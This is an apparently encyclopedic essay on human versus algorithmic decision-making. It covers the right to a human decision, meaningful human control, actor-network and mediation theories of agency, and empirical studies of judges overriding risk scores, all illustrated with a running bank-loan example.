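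Huq had already objected that the hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy. But people can have good reason to keep an institution even if nobody can demand its benefits. For example, a prisoner who has no right to a pardon could still object if the state abolished pardons.

### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) considers software that is unbiased and always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She thinks that a man facing life in prison, or denial of coverage for a treatment that could save him, would still deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for his life. She calls this bearing the moral weight and sees it as part of "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply because they are moral agents.

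Susienka argues that AI cannot bear this weight because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. She also argues that a judge must endorse the software's verdict for the particular defendant, rather than just read it out. She doubts that a power to override the software would help much, because people with that power come under pressure to agree with it. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

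She also thinks handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may begin to ask whether the law is just. If software imposes the sentence, fewer people have reason to ask, and citizens may gradually stop feeling responsible for their society's laws. This is a reason to keep judges even if defendants do not care who sentences them.

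Huq replies that human decisions can be degrading too. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger, who judges her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. She might find software less humiliating. Huq gives the example of Woebot, an automated therapist that some people find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

Susienka could answer that the hurried official does not bear the moral weight either. That seems right, but it makes her standard much harder to meet. A right to a human decision would not be enough, because the human would also have to be attentive, and a welfare office with thousands of claims may not have enough staff to consider each one carefully.

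She would still let people choose an AI judge, for example because human judges had treated them unfairly. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she leaves public debate to settle which decisions must stay with people. She expects these to concern liberty, health and relationships. Most loan decisions would probably fall outside that list, even though the baker in the earlier example lost a lease because of the refusal.

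### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq argues against a right to a human decision, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of one. He writes about state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare. Because people already design and train the software that governments use, he thinks the right can only mean that a person must judge the case after the software has classified someone. European data protection law contains a version of this right.

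Huq's main objection is that software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks that both can do, so requiring a human decision may lead to a worse one. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. The people who took over had a far lower success rate.

The hardest case for him is Catherine Taylor's, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, by mistake, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that people like her should be able to appeal to a human being.

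Huq replies that others would appeal too, including a group he imagines as "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the software correctly refused but who would persuade the reviewer. People with more money or education may also be more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. He also cites evidence that human overrides usually make predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq judges a system by the total number of wrong decisions it produces, not by one person's case.

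The number of wrong decisions can be misleading, however. Suppose 100 refused applicants appeal to a loan officer. Ten of them have mistakes in their records and really have a 3 per cent chance of default. The other 90 have the 12 per cent chance that the agency reported. The officer grants loans to eight of the ten, but also to 15 of the 90, so she adds more errors than she corrects. With the earlier figures of 1,000 euros gained on a repaid loan and 9,000 lost on a default, the bank gains an average of 700 euros on each of the eight loans and loses an average of 200 on each of the 15. The appeals therefore bring in 2,600 euros, before the cost of the officer's time.

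If the 15 were smooth talkers with a 20 per cent chance of default, each loan would cost the bank 1,000 euros on average, and the appeals would lose the bank 9,400 euros. So whether appeals are worthwhile depends on who wins them and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Huq points out that in bail cases a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He uses the phrase more loosely than statisticians do, to mean at a minimum that the software does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. On this view, Catherine Taylor has a complaint if the system that classified her was flawed, but not merely because it made a mistake about her. That is hard to accept, because even an excellent system will sometimes use a wrong record, and the person concerned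 needs someone to correct it.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese largely agrees with Huq and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Its users are apparently more likely to return to eBay than people who never had a dispute.

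### If the machine is more accurate

If software predicts better than any person, much of the case for individual attention disappears, because one reason for looking closely at an applicant was to get the right answer. That leaves the applicant's claim to correct the record and to add facts that the software did not have.

Greater accuracy doesn't affect Weizenbaum's distinction. A more accurate score lets the bank better predict who will default, but it doesn't measure how bad a default is. Huq agrees with Weizenbaum to the extent that he thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component.

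The arguments from role reversal and dignity also hold, because neither assumes that people judge more accurately than machines. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say explicitly that their argument would hold even if machines produced better results in every way. But acting on these arguments would then mean accepting more mistakes. Suppose that judges wrongly imprison 30 of every 1,000 defendants and that software would wrongly imprison 10. Keeping the judges would wrongly imprison 20 more people, and it would be hard to convince those 20 that this respected them. If the figures were 11 and 10, the case for keeping the judges would be much stronger.

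### Meaningful human control

One can also require human control without requiring a person to decide every case. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), where they set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
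- Tracing: one can trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its abilities and likely effects, and who also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

On this account, a loan officer who signs every refusal without understanding the score does not give the bank meaningful control. A fully automated system could be under meaningful control if it met both conditions.

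The system that refused the baker failed the tracking condition. The bank had a reason to refuse people who do not pay their bills, but the unpaid bill was someone else's. Tracking also fails if the agency counts late payments as defaults while the bank cares only about loans that are never repaid. The bank could test for such failures by changing one fact at a time in sample applications. The result should change if the bank thinks that fact is important and stay the same otherwise.

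The tracing condition is not met either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person who both understands the system and feels responsible for its use. The loan officer knows that a refused applicant may blame him, but he does not understand the score. An analyst at the agency understands it but may not think she owes the baker anything. The bank could meet the condition by teaching its head of credit how the score works and how often it is wrong, and by making clear to her that she is responsible for its use.

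It is harder to settle whose reasons the system should track. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to immigrants could build software that served this aim perfectly, under a manager who understood it completely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can exclude this case because they require the system to track moral reasons. But then people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about whether a system is under control. Someone who thinks a bank should weigh an applicant's interest in getting credit could claim that a system tracking only the bank's profits is not under meaningful human control.

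The philosopher Linda Eggert has raised three problems with the popular notion of meaningful human control. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) lists them as compliance, dignity and responsibility. Eggert was writing about lethal weapons, but Wilson and colleagues see the same problems in finance and healthcare.

A person with full control over lending decisions can still break the rules. If a prejudiced loan officer overrides the score for applicants he dislikes, the bank might comply better with anti-discrimination law if he had less control.

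Control over a system raises a problem of dignity because it doesn't require attention to the person being judged. The head of credit may understand the score thoroughly and monitor its results every month without ever learning the baker's name. If Susienka is right about what people deserve when the stakes are high, this kind of control does not provide it.

A bank can put someone in charge without giving them enough power for blame to be fair. If the head of credit understands the score but the board ignores her warnings, she becomes one of Yeung's crumple zones. The tracing condition does not prevent this, because it requires her to understand the system and accept that others may blame her, but not to have the authority to change it.

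Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for language about human involvement that makes a system look better than it is. They recommend asking what effect the person actually has on the decisions.

In 2022 the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". The Regulatory Review reports that, under its principles, people should be able to opt out of automated systems and have a human alternative "where appropriate". A bank could keep such a promise without giving refused applicants an independent human judgment, by sending them to an employee who always follows the algorithm's score.

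Calls for humans to stay in control of AI can also express a broader concern, that people could lose the ability to direct AI at all. This is different from the concern that nobody considered the baker's application. If a bank's board set the threshold and could switch the software off at any time, the bank could automate every refusal and still claim that humans were in control.

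## Accounts that reject the line between human and technology

Several philosophers and sociologists reject the distinction between humans and technology that people assume when they ask whether humans control a bank's lending. They argue that when an officer refuses a loan because of a score, the refusal comes from the officer and the score together. They disagree about what follows for responsibility, and some of them oppose automated decisions as firmly as the digital humanists do.

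### The gunman and the gun

The French philosopher and anthropologist Bruno Latour gave the best-known version of this view. It forms part of actor-network theory, which describes society as networks of people and things. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he discusses two slogans from the American gun control debate. Supporters of control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. On the first view, carrying a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. On the second, a gun only makes killing quicker and does not affect whether the person holding it is good or bad.

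Latour thinks both sides mistakenly suppose that the person and the gun have fixed goals before they come together. Someone may want only to injure an enemy and then, with a gun in hand, want to kill him. Latour calls this change of goal "translation". The actor is the combination of citizen and gun. The gun changes too, because a gun in a drawer is different from a gun pointed at somebody.

Since "agent" usually suggests a person, Latour uses "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. His principle of symmetry is that one should describe people and things in the same terms, without deciding beforehand which of them acted. Action then belongs to the whole association of actants. For example, a woman needs a launch pad and many other people and things to go into space, though a headline may mention only her. Latour similarly writes that B-52 bombers do not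 fly, but the US Air Force does.

"The loan officer refused the baker" would be a headline of this kind. The refusal also depended on the telephone company's records, the agency's model, the board's cutoff and the software that put the score on the officer's screen. Goals can change too. The officer may at first have wanted to know whether the baker could repay 10,000 euros, while the agency built its score to rank borrowers for many lenders. After a year of using the score, the officer may mainly want to keep every approved loan below 8 per cent. A bank could look for this change by asking some officers what they want to know about an applicant before they see the score, and others afterwards.

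Latour also distinguishes intermediaries, which pass something on unchanged, from mediators, which transform it. The postal service that delivers the letter of refusal is an intermediary, while the score is a mediator because it turns years of payments, including a stranger's telephone bill, into one number. People rarely notice this while things are going well. Latour's example is an overhead projector, which a lecturer takes for granted until it breaks down and repairers start adjusting lenses and tightening bulbs. The baker's complaint would similarly reveal a long chain of companies and records where the officer had seen only the figure "10 per cent".

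He concludes that the various actants must share responsibility for an action. This is reasonable as a claim about causes. One lesson of the theory, as *Actor-Networks and Taking Responsibility* (Waelbers, 2011) summarizes it, is that no single human or technology determines the outcome. But people can deserve blame for outcomes they did not determine alone. For example, a bank robber is no less guilty for needing a getaway car.

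### What a score shows and hides

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek brings Latour's ideas into ethics. He argues that technologies shape both what people do and what they see. *Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) takes its account of action from Latour and Madeleine Akrich, who wrote that artefacts contain "scripts" for their users. Drivers slow down for a speed bump because it can damage their cars, whereas a road sign works only through its meaning. A script makes some actions easier and others harder. Lending software could do this by letting an officer refuse a loan with one click but requiring a written justification to approve one above the cutoff.

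Verbeek's account of perception draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde. Someone who reads a thermometer doesn't feel heat or cold, but gets a number to interpret. Ihde observed that instruments amplify some aspects of reality and reduce others. An infrared photograph of a tree loses most of what the naked eye would see, but it can reveal whether the tree is healthy. A credit score likewise amplifies an applicant's record of payments and reduces nearly everything else. If the officer sees the score before meeting the baker, the officer may see the baker mainly as a 10 per cent risk.

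The closest parallel to the loan is a prenatal scan discussed in Verbeek (2008), *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*. Dutch couples could have the scan early in pregnancy. Doctors use it to measure the thickness of the fetus's neck and, usually with a blood test, calculate the risk of Down's syndrome. To be certain, the couple needs a further test, amniocentesis, which Verbeek reports causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 250 cases. If 500 women who each have a risk of 1 in 500 took that test, it would on average detect one fetus with Down's syndrome and cause two miscarriages. The couple has to weigh those outcomes against each other because the risk figure exists, but the figure doesn't show how to weigh them.

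Verbeek considers the scan's most important effect to be that it makes expectant parents decide about their child. Even refusing the scan becomes a deliberate choice, and where most couples accept it, others may think the refusal irresponsible. Credit scores have changed the position of loan officers in a similar way. Lending to a familiar shopkeeper without a score was once normal business, but an officer who does so today is ignoring available information and will have to explain why if the shopkeeper defaults.

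Technology can affect the judgement of people who are not using it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly but did not dispute the mistake. The Vincennes carried Aegis, an advanced system for tracking and targeting aircraft, and the captains of the other ships assumed that its crew knew something they didn't. A loan officer who has known an applicant for years might defer to an outside agency's score for the same reason.

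### Composite agency and its critics

Verbeek concludes that moral agency belongs to people and technologies in combination. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) reconstructs his argument, mainly from his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011). A moral agent needs intentions and freedom, and artefacts on their own seem to have neither. But people's intentions are directed at a world they mostly reach through artefacts, and their freedom depends on what those artefacts let them do. Nobody is absolutely free, so some degree of freedom must be enough for moral agency. Verbeek therefore assigns both intention and freedom to the person and the artefact together.

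He adds that artefacts often have effects nobody intended. Consumers bought energy-saving light bulbs to use less electricity, but because the bulbs were cheap to run, people began to light gardens and other places that used to be dark, and consumption rose.

Arzroomchilar and Novotný admire his examples but reject the conclusion. They point out that when someone looks at a landscape through binoculars, the binoculars affect what the person can see, but only the person is looking. In the light bulb example, only people could have foreseen the danger and taken precautions.

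They also argue that the theory counts too many things as parts of moral agents. Suppose Mary meets a man she hates and kills him, in one version with a gun from her car and in another with a sharp stone she picks up. If the gun is part of a moral agent because it shaped what she did, so is the stone, and so are the branches that make a walker change direction in a forest. Verbeek could reply that a designer gave the gun its script, whereas nobody designed the stone. But then artefacts are special because of a human decision, which gives people back the distinct position he wanted to take from them.

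Their remaining objection, which matters most to a lender, is that Verbeek's theory applies equally to pencils and self-driving cars, although they differ greatly in what they can do. A bank might begin with a printed table of default rates, move on to a purchased score and end with software that approves loans and retrains itself. All three mediate between the bank and its applicants, but a theory of responsibility should also explain what changes at each step, which the idea of mediation alone cannot do.

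A related view still centres on the person but counts some tools as part of the person's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They suggest that interfering with such an object can be as serious as interfering with the person.

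A credit score does not meet the last of these conditions, because the officer never saw the records behind it, let alone accepted them. Even if a score did become part of the officer's mind, the officer could hardly use it as an excuse, just as Otto could not excuse a missed appointment by blaming his notebook.

### Agents without responsibility

Between these accounts and the view that only humans act, some philosophers take intermediate positions. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, accept that a machine can be a moral agent but deny that this makes it responsible. They count something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

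- Interactivity: it and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside prompt.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes, for example by learning.

It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It does not need a mind.

Whether something meets the conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features that an observer takes into account. A scoring model that stays the same from year to year and produces a number only when a bank requests one is not an agent, because it neither acts unprompted nor learns. If the agency's system instead collects new repayment data every night and adjusts its own model, it looks autonomous and adaptable to the banks that buy its scores. It may not look adaptable to a programmer who can see all the code, including the fixed procedure for making the adjustments.

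Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. They use "accountable" in a weak sense, to mean that the agent is the source of the good or evil and that people may correct, disconnect or delete it. An agency that deletes a bad model is not punishing it. Their view is attractive in practice because it lets people condemn and stop what a system does without first finding someone to blame.

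In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Floridi turns to the people involved in harms that result from many individually harmless actions. Suppose a town's eight banks all buy scores from one agency, and each independently decides to refuse anyone above 10 per cent. Any one of these decisions would be harmless alone, since a refused applicant could try the bank next door, but together they mean that nobody in the town with a score of 12 per cent can borrow.

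Floridi proposes that everyone who causally contributed to such an outcome should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they should be exempt. He draws partly on strict liability, the legal rule that someone can owe compensation without being at fault. If all eight banks know in advance that they will be held responsible for the result, each has a reason to find out what the others are doing. As with Kiener's view, however, the refused applicant learns that everyone is responsible but not whom to approach first.

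The philosopher Deborah Johnson keeps responsibility with humans but insists that artefacts belong in the analysis. In a 2006 paper she argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Bengtsson (2018), in *Ethics Exists in Communication*, describes Johnson's five conditions for behaviour to count as action. The agent must do something outwardly, an inner state must cause it, it must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers can meet these four conditions but fail the fifth, which requires the inner state to be mental and to include an intention to act.

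Johnson and Mario Verdicchio later applied this approach to the Volkswagen fraud, in which engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish the causal agency of artefacts from the intentional agency of people, and add "triadic agency" for what users, designers and artefacts do together. Although the software could not have intended to deceive anyone, the engineers needed it to deceive regulators on that scale, so any explanation of the fraud has to include it.

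In the loan case, the officer, the agency's developers and the score all contribute to the refusal, but only the officer and the developers can answer for it. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, object that Johnson and Verdicchio largely overlook how often people themselves behave automatically. An officer who applies the 8 per cent cutoff to the fortieth file of the day may not form much of an intention. Johnson could reply that the officer can still stop and think, and deserves blame for not doing so when something is plainly wrong with a file.

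### Is anyone left to hold responsible?

In *Moral Agency Without Responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt, Gimpel and Bayer (2020) argue that only humans are agents. They criticise Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek for obscuring this by including the behaviour of computers in their ideas of moral agency.

They object to Floridi that an agent without responsibility is an empty notion. When people call someone a moral agent, they normally mean that they can ask that person for reasons, blame them and expect them to do better. None of this applies to a scoring model. Floridi could answer that the label draws attention to systems that need watching even when no person has done anything wrong. But a bank can watch a scoring model without calling it an agent, just as it can watch a leaking roof.

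Fritz and colleagues argue that composite agency either leaves no one to hold responsible or is circular. Suppose the combination of officer and score refused the baker. The baker cannot question a combination or demand an apology from it. If the baker should turn to the officer instead, defenders of the account have to explain why the officer and not the score. The obvious explanation is that the officer can understand reasons and act on them, but then the account depends on the distinction it was supposed to replace. The account is also circular if it uses technology to explain how the officer became an agent, because somebody had to be able to act before anyone could build or use a score.

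This is a serious objection, but Verbeek does assign responsibility to designers. He argues that they do "ethics by other means", since what they build influences how other people act. This gives them a specific responsibility beyond making a product that works. At a minimum, they should try to find out whether the product will have undesirable effects on its users' behaviour. He admits this is difficult, because people put things to new uses. He notes that the telephone began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. Similarly, a credit agency that designed its score for small loans might discover that landlords were using it to choose tenants.

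According to Arzroomchilar and Novotný, Verbeek has also said that it is a misreading to think he gives technologies the kind of agency that people have. They find this hard to reconcile with the rest of his work, in which humans and artefacts are equally parts of a whole. The two claims are compatible, however, if the parts of a whole can differ. No one in an orchestra could play a symphony alone, but the conductor can still fault the oboist, and not the oboe, for coming in late. Similarly, Verbeek can hold that the officer and the score refused the baker together and that only the officer can be at fault. He then needs to explain what makes people different, and Fritz and colleagues are right that the idea of a composite does not explain this.

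Bengtsson defends Latour, arguing that he denies only that the human subject is master of the world, not that it exists. On her reading, the loan officer makes real choices, but never from a position outside all technology. She also thinks Latour's refusal to place people above things is an ethical stance, although he presents it as a description. Her own interest is in how people behave with technology in daily life. When her young daughters amused themselves by making Siri, Apple's voice assistant, say dirty words, she told them to treat it nicely and eventually removed it from her phone.

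Bengtsson describes a more practical use of actor-network theory, which Lucas Introna calls "disclosive ethics". An analyst looks for "closure", in which one option out of many becomes fixed and starts to seem natural. The board that adopted the 8 per cent cutoff may have argued for hours over whether to set it at 8 or 12. Five years later, new officers may think of 8 per cent as the point at which loans become unsafe. An analyst using disclosive ethics would recover the argument and identify the applicants the cutoff excluded. Bengtsson points out that this can be done only in retrospect and that it gives little guidance on what to choose next.

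One can also keep most of these insights without redefining agency. Brey (2014) denies that artefacts are moral agents but holds that they play important moral roles. He proposes a "structural ethics" to study networks of people and things, alongside the ordinary ethics of what individuals do. Structural ethics might cover how a town's eight banks came to depend on one agency, while ordinary ethics covers whether a particular officer was careless. This approach seems better, since it keeps everything in Latour's description of the refusal and still lets the baker distinguish the people, who can answer for it, from the things involved.

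### A child, a wristband and several therapists

Kropp and Renner, a sociologist and a child psychiatrist, develop a similar idea through a therapy case, a composite of observations from two research projects. Noah learned to wash his hands carefully when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Two years later he could not stop, and he no longer wanted his father to use the same sink. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance. When it detects rising stress, it gives a gentle impulse, which is his cue to use the techniques he learned in therapy.

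It is hard to say who acts freely and who acts automatically in Noah's case. His washing began as a sensible choice and became a compulsion. The wristband, which is meant to restore his ability to choose, may begin by following fixed rules and later adjust its own thresholds as it collects data. Kropp and Renner use the term "co-agency" for what Noah, the wristband and the therapists do together, and argue that nobody can attribute responsibility to any one of them alone.

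The goals of the therapy can also change. The family learns from the timing of the impulses which situations upset Noah most. If they began to avoid those situations, the wristband would go off less often and everyone might think he was improving. The therapists would consider this a failure, because avoidance strengthens his fear. A bank faces the same danger if it judges its officers by the average score of the loans they approve, because they can raise that average by rejecting every unusual applicant, including many who would have repaid.

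Kropp and Renner acknowledge that when responsibility is distributed in this way, the therapists, technicians and family may each assume that someone else is taking care of the problem. They offer seven guidelines in response. One is that people must remain able to decide without the technology, just as pilots practise landing without the autopilot. Therapists should be able to judge a patient's progress with or without the sensor data, and to disregard the data when the situation calls for it. A bank could follow this guideline by having its officers assess some applications each month before they see the score. Another guideline is that designs should stay open to revision, because unusual needs are harder to meet once a system is established.

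The guidelines do not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Kropp and Renner say they are not offering a definitive answer, but two of their remarks point towards one. They write that people cannot readily delegate responsibility to technology, because people can deliberately change technology and it cannot change itself. The claim that technology cannot change itself is too strong for a wristband that adjusts its own thresholds, though the wristband cannot decide whether Noah should be wearing it. They also observe that particular people authorise the introduction of an AI system, and that the system never does so itself. At the bank, this would be whoever signed the contract with the agency. Even in a network where everything affects everything else, somebody usually had the authority to decide against using the score.

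### Rejecting the line and rejecting automation

Cecez-Kecmanovic (2025), in *Ethics in the world of automated algorithmic decision-making*, argues that people who see no firm line between humans and machines should still be wary of letting machines decide. She builds on agential realism, the theory of Karen Barad, a philosopher who trained as a physicist.

Barad starts from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. Light behaves like a wave in some experiments and like a stream of particles in others, and Bohr held that it made no sense to ask which it was without specifying an apparatus. Barad extends this to people and things in general, arguing that they acquire definite properties through "intra-action" rather than existing with those properties first and then interacting. Every apparatus makes a "cut" between what measures and what is measured, and a different apparatus would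 make a different cut. The results are real, and those who take part in making the cut are accountable for what it includes and excludes.

In lending, this means that the applicant became "an applicant with a 12 per cent risk" through the agency's definition of default, its choice of data and its way of grouping borrowers, rather than having that risk before the agency scored her. If the agency had counted only loans that are never repaid as defaults, her risk might have been 4 per cent. One can accept this much without quantum physics, because the reference class problem already showed that a single person has no single probability. Barad adds that the score helps to make the applicant into what it describes. A woman who cannot borrow because of her score may miss a payment because she lacks the loan, and her next score will then be worse.

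Cecez-Kecmanovic combines Barad's theory with the relational ethics of the anthropologist Jarrett Zigon. She argues that the usual ethical theories, which she calls humanist, cannot explain why systems designed to act ethically still discriminate and do harm. In her view, such systems cannot be ethical because they cannot meet the ethical demands of the people they assess. She concludes that the idea of automating decisions in complex social processes is flawed and dangerous.

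So she reaches much the same practical conclusion as the digital humanists while rejecting their starting point. But an officer with a paper form also divides applicants into categories, so if categories alone did the harm, replacing the software with a person would not help. She needs to identify something a person can do for an applicant that software cannot, and that looks rather like the line between humans and technology that she rejects. Perhaps she could instead distinguish arrangements by whether the applicant can say something that changes the outcome. A bank whose officer may never depart from the score would then be as bad as one with no officer.

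In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), the political geographer Louise Amoore criticises the hope that responsibility can rest securely with a "human in the loop". She argues that this person has learned to see the world partly through algorithms, and that the algorithms have learned from what people did before. Software for robotic surgery, for example, can learn from recordings of human surgeons at work. An officer who has read an algorithm's scores for ten years therefore cannot judge them independently.

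Amoore also argues that doubt is lost when people act on a model's output. A model contains many weighted possibilities but reduces them to one output, often a number between 0 and 1, and the alternatives disappear from view when somebody acts on that number. She wants people to keep the alternatives and the doubt in sight. She thinks demands for transparent algorithms miss this, because neither people nor machines can give a complete account of themselves.

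Uncertainty about a probability can be harmless to a bank that decides by average profit or loss. Suppose the agency reports a 12 per cent risk of default, but the applicant's risk is equally likely to be 6 or 18 per cent, depending on something the agency does not know. If the bank would gain 1,000 euros if she repaid and lose 9,000 if she defaulted, lending to her would lose 200 euros on average, the same as if her risk were known to be 12 per cent. Showing the officer both figures would not change the decision if the bank could learn nothing more.

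It matters a great deal if the officer can find out more. Suppose a call to the applicant's main customer would reveal which figure is right. At 6 per cent the bank should lend and would gain 400 euros on average (0.94 × 1,000 − 0.06 × 9,000), and at 18 per cent it should refuse and would lose nothing. The call is therefore worth an average of 200 euros to the bank. An officer who sees only "12 per cent" cannot know that the call is worth making, so the bank would refuse all such applicants, although half of them would have been good customers.

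## What happens when a person has the last word: the experiments

The power to override an algorithm is useful only to a person who can tell when the algorithm is wrong, so an organisation that grants this power may have less human control over its decisions than it seems to. Researchers in courts and laboratories have tested how well people recognise such errors. They have also studied whom people blame when a person and an algorithm get something wrong together.

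### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

"Automation bias" is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. It leads to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. A loan officer who overlooks a forged payslip because the applicant's score was only 3 per cent commits an error of omission. Refusing the baker because of a stranger's telephone bill was an error of commission.

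*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that these policies assume people can do this well, although research suggests that they can't. People accept wrong advice and override correct advice. Giving officials the power to override advice does not help them judge whether it is correct.

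Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, appoint an employee to check its output and blame the employee for any errors the employee misses. Wilson and colleagues base their criticism of "humanwashing" partly on this argument. Green wants agencies to show that evidence supports their proposed form of oversight before they adopt an algorithm.

Whether he is right depends on how well people oversee algorithms, which may vary by task and person.

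### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large city on the American east coast. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again. For each case, the judge gets a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The study covered 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, which the court had assigned almost at random to 62 judges.

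These judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, or 18 per cent overall.

A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which means she uses a different threshold even if she agrees with its ranking of defendants by risk. Or she might think the ranking is wrong, and so claim to predict better than the algorithm. To test that claim, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

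Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But some judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a certain level. Because cases are assigned at random, these judges get the same mix as their colleagues, so their results show roughly how all such defendants behave once released. Angelova and colleagues used the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released all of these defendants.

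In the study, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more people for every 1,000 released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after police arrested another defendant, who was on release, for a serious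 violent offence.

These results support Green's argument for most judges, but not all. Letting only the best judges override would require identifying them, and the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise for that.

A bank would have the same problem. Suppose an officer approves 100 applicants who each have a 12 per cent probability of default, and only eight default instead of the expected 12. The officer may be good at judging borrowers. But an officer with no skill would get eight or fewer defaults about 14 per cent of the time, so about seven out of 50 unskilled officers would do this well by luck. The bank would learn even less from the officer's refusals, because it wouldn't see whether those applicants would have defaulted.

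The judges also had little chance to add anything, because they usually decided from the report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. A loan officer who talks to an applicant for half an hour might do better. The method also suits bail because the law gives judges a single aim. In sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims, an override that looks like a bad prediction could reflect an aim that the score leaves out.

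Angelova and colleagues summarise studies of other professions, which had mixed results. Managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not fit.

### Why a recommendation is more than a prediction

People with the power to override may also change their decisions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The way the algorithm calculated risk did not change.

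Decisions not to require money rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have had a cause other than the recommendation, because the new policy also obliged judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she attributes to the recommendation an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. This suggests that judges did not use the algorithm only to predict behaviour, because the recommendation should then have made no difference.

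She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. They were obviously low-risk, so the risk level gave judges no new information about them. Yet the share who did not have to pay rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. A judge who releases someone on her own initiative takes the blame if he commits a crime, but if she was following official advice, some of the blame goes to whoever wrote it.

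The threshold formula shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a bank considers a default nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good, which gives a threshold of 10 per cent. A loan officer who expects a reprimand for every default might consider a default 19 times as bad, and will then refuse anyone above 5 per cent. If the bank adds an on-screen recommendation to approve applicants below 10 per cent, and managers stop reprimanding officers who follow it, an applicant with a 7 per cent probability of default now gets the loan, although the applicant and the score are the same.

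Albright did not observe what judges were afraid of, so her explanation is an inference. The judges might instead have taken the recommendation as an instruction, or concluded from it that jail before trial does more harm than they had thought.

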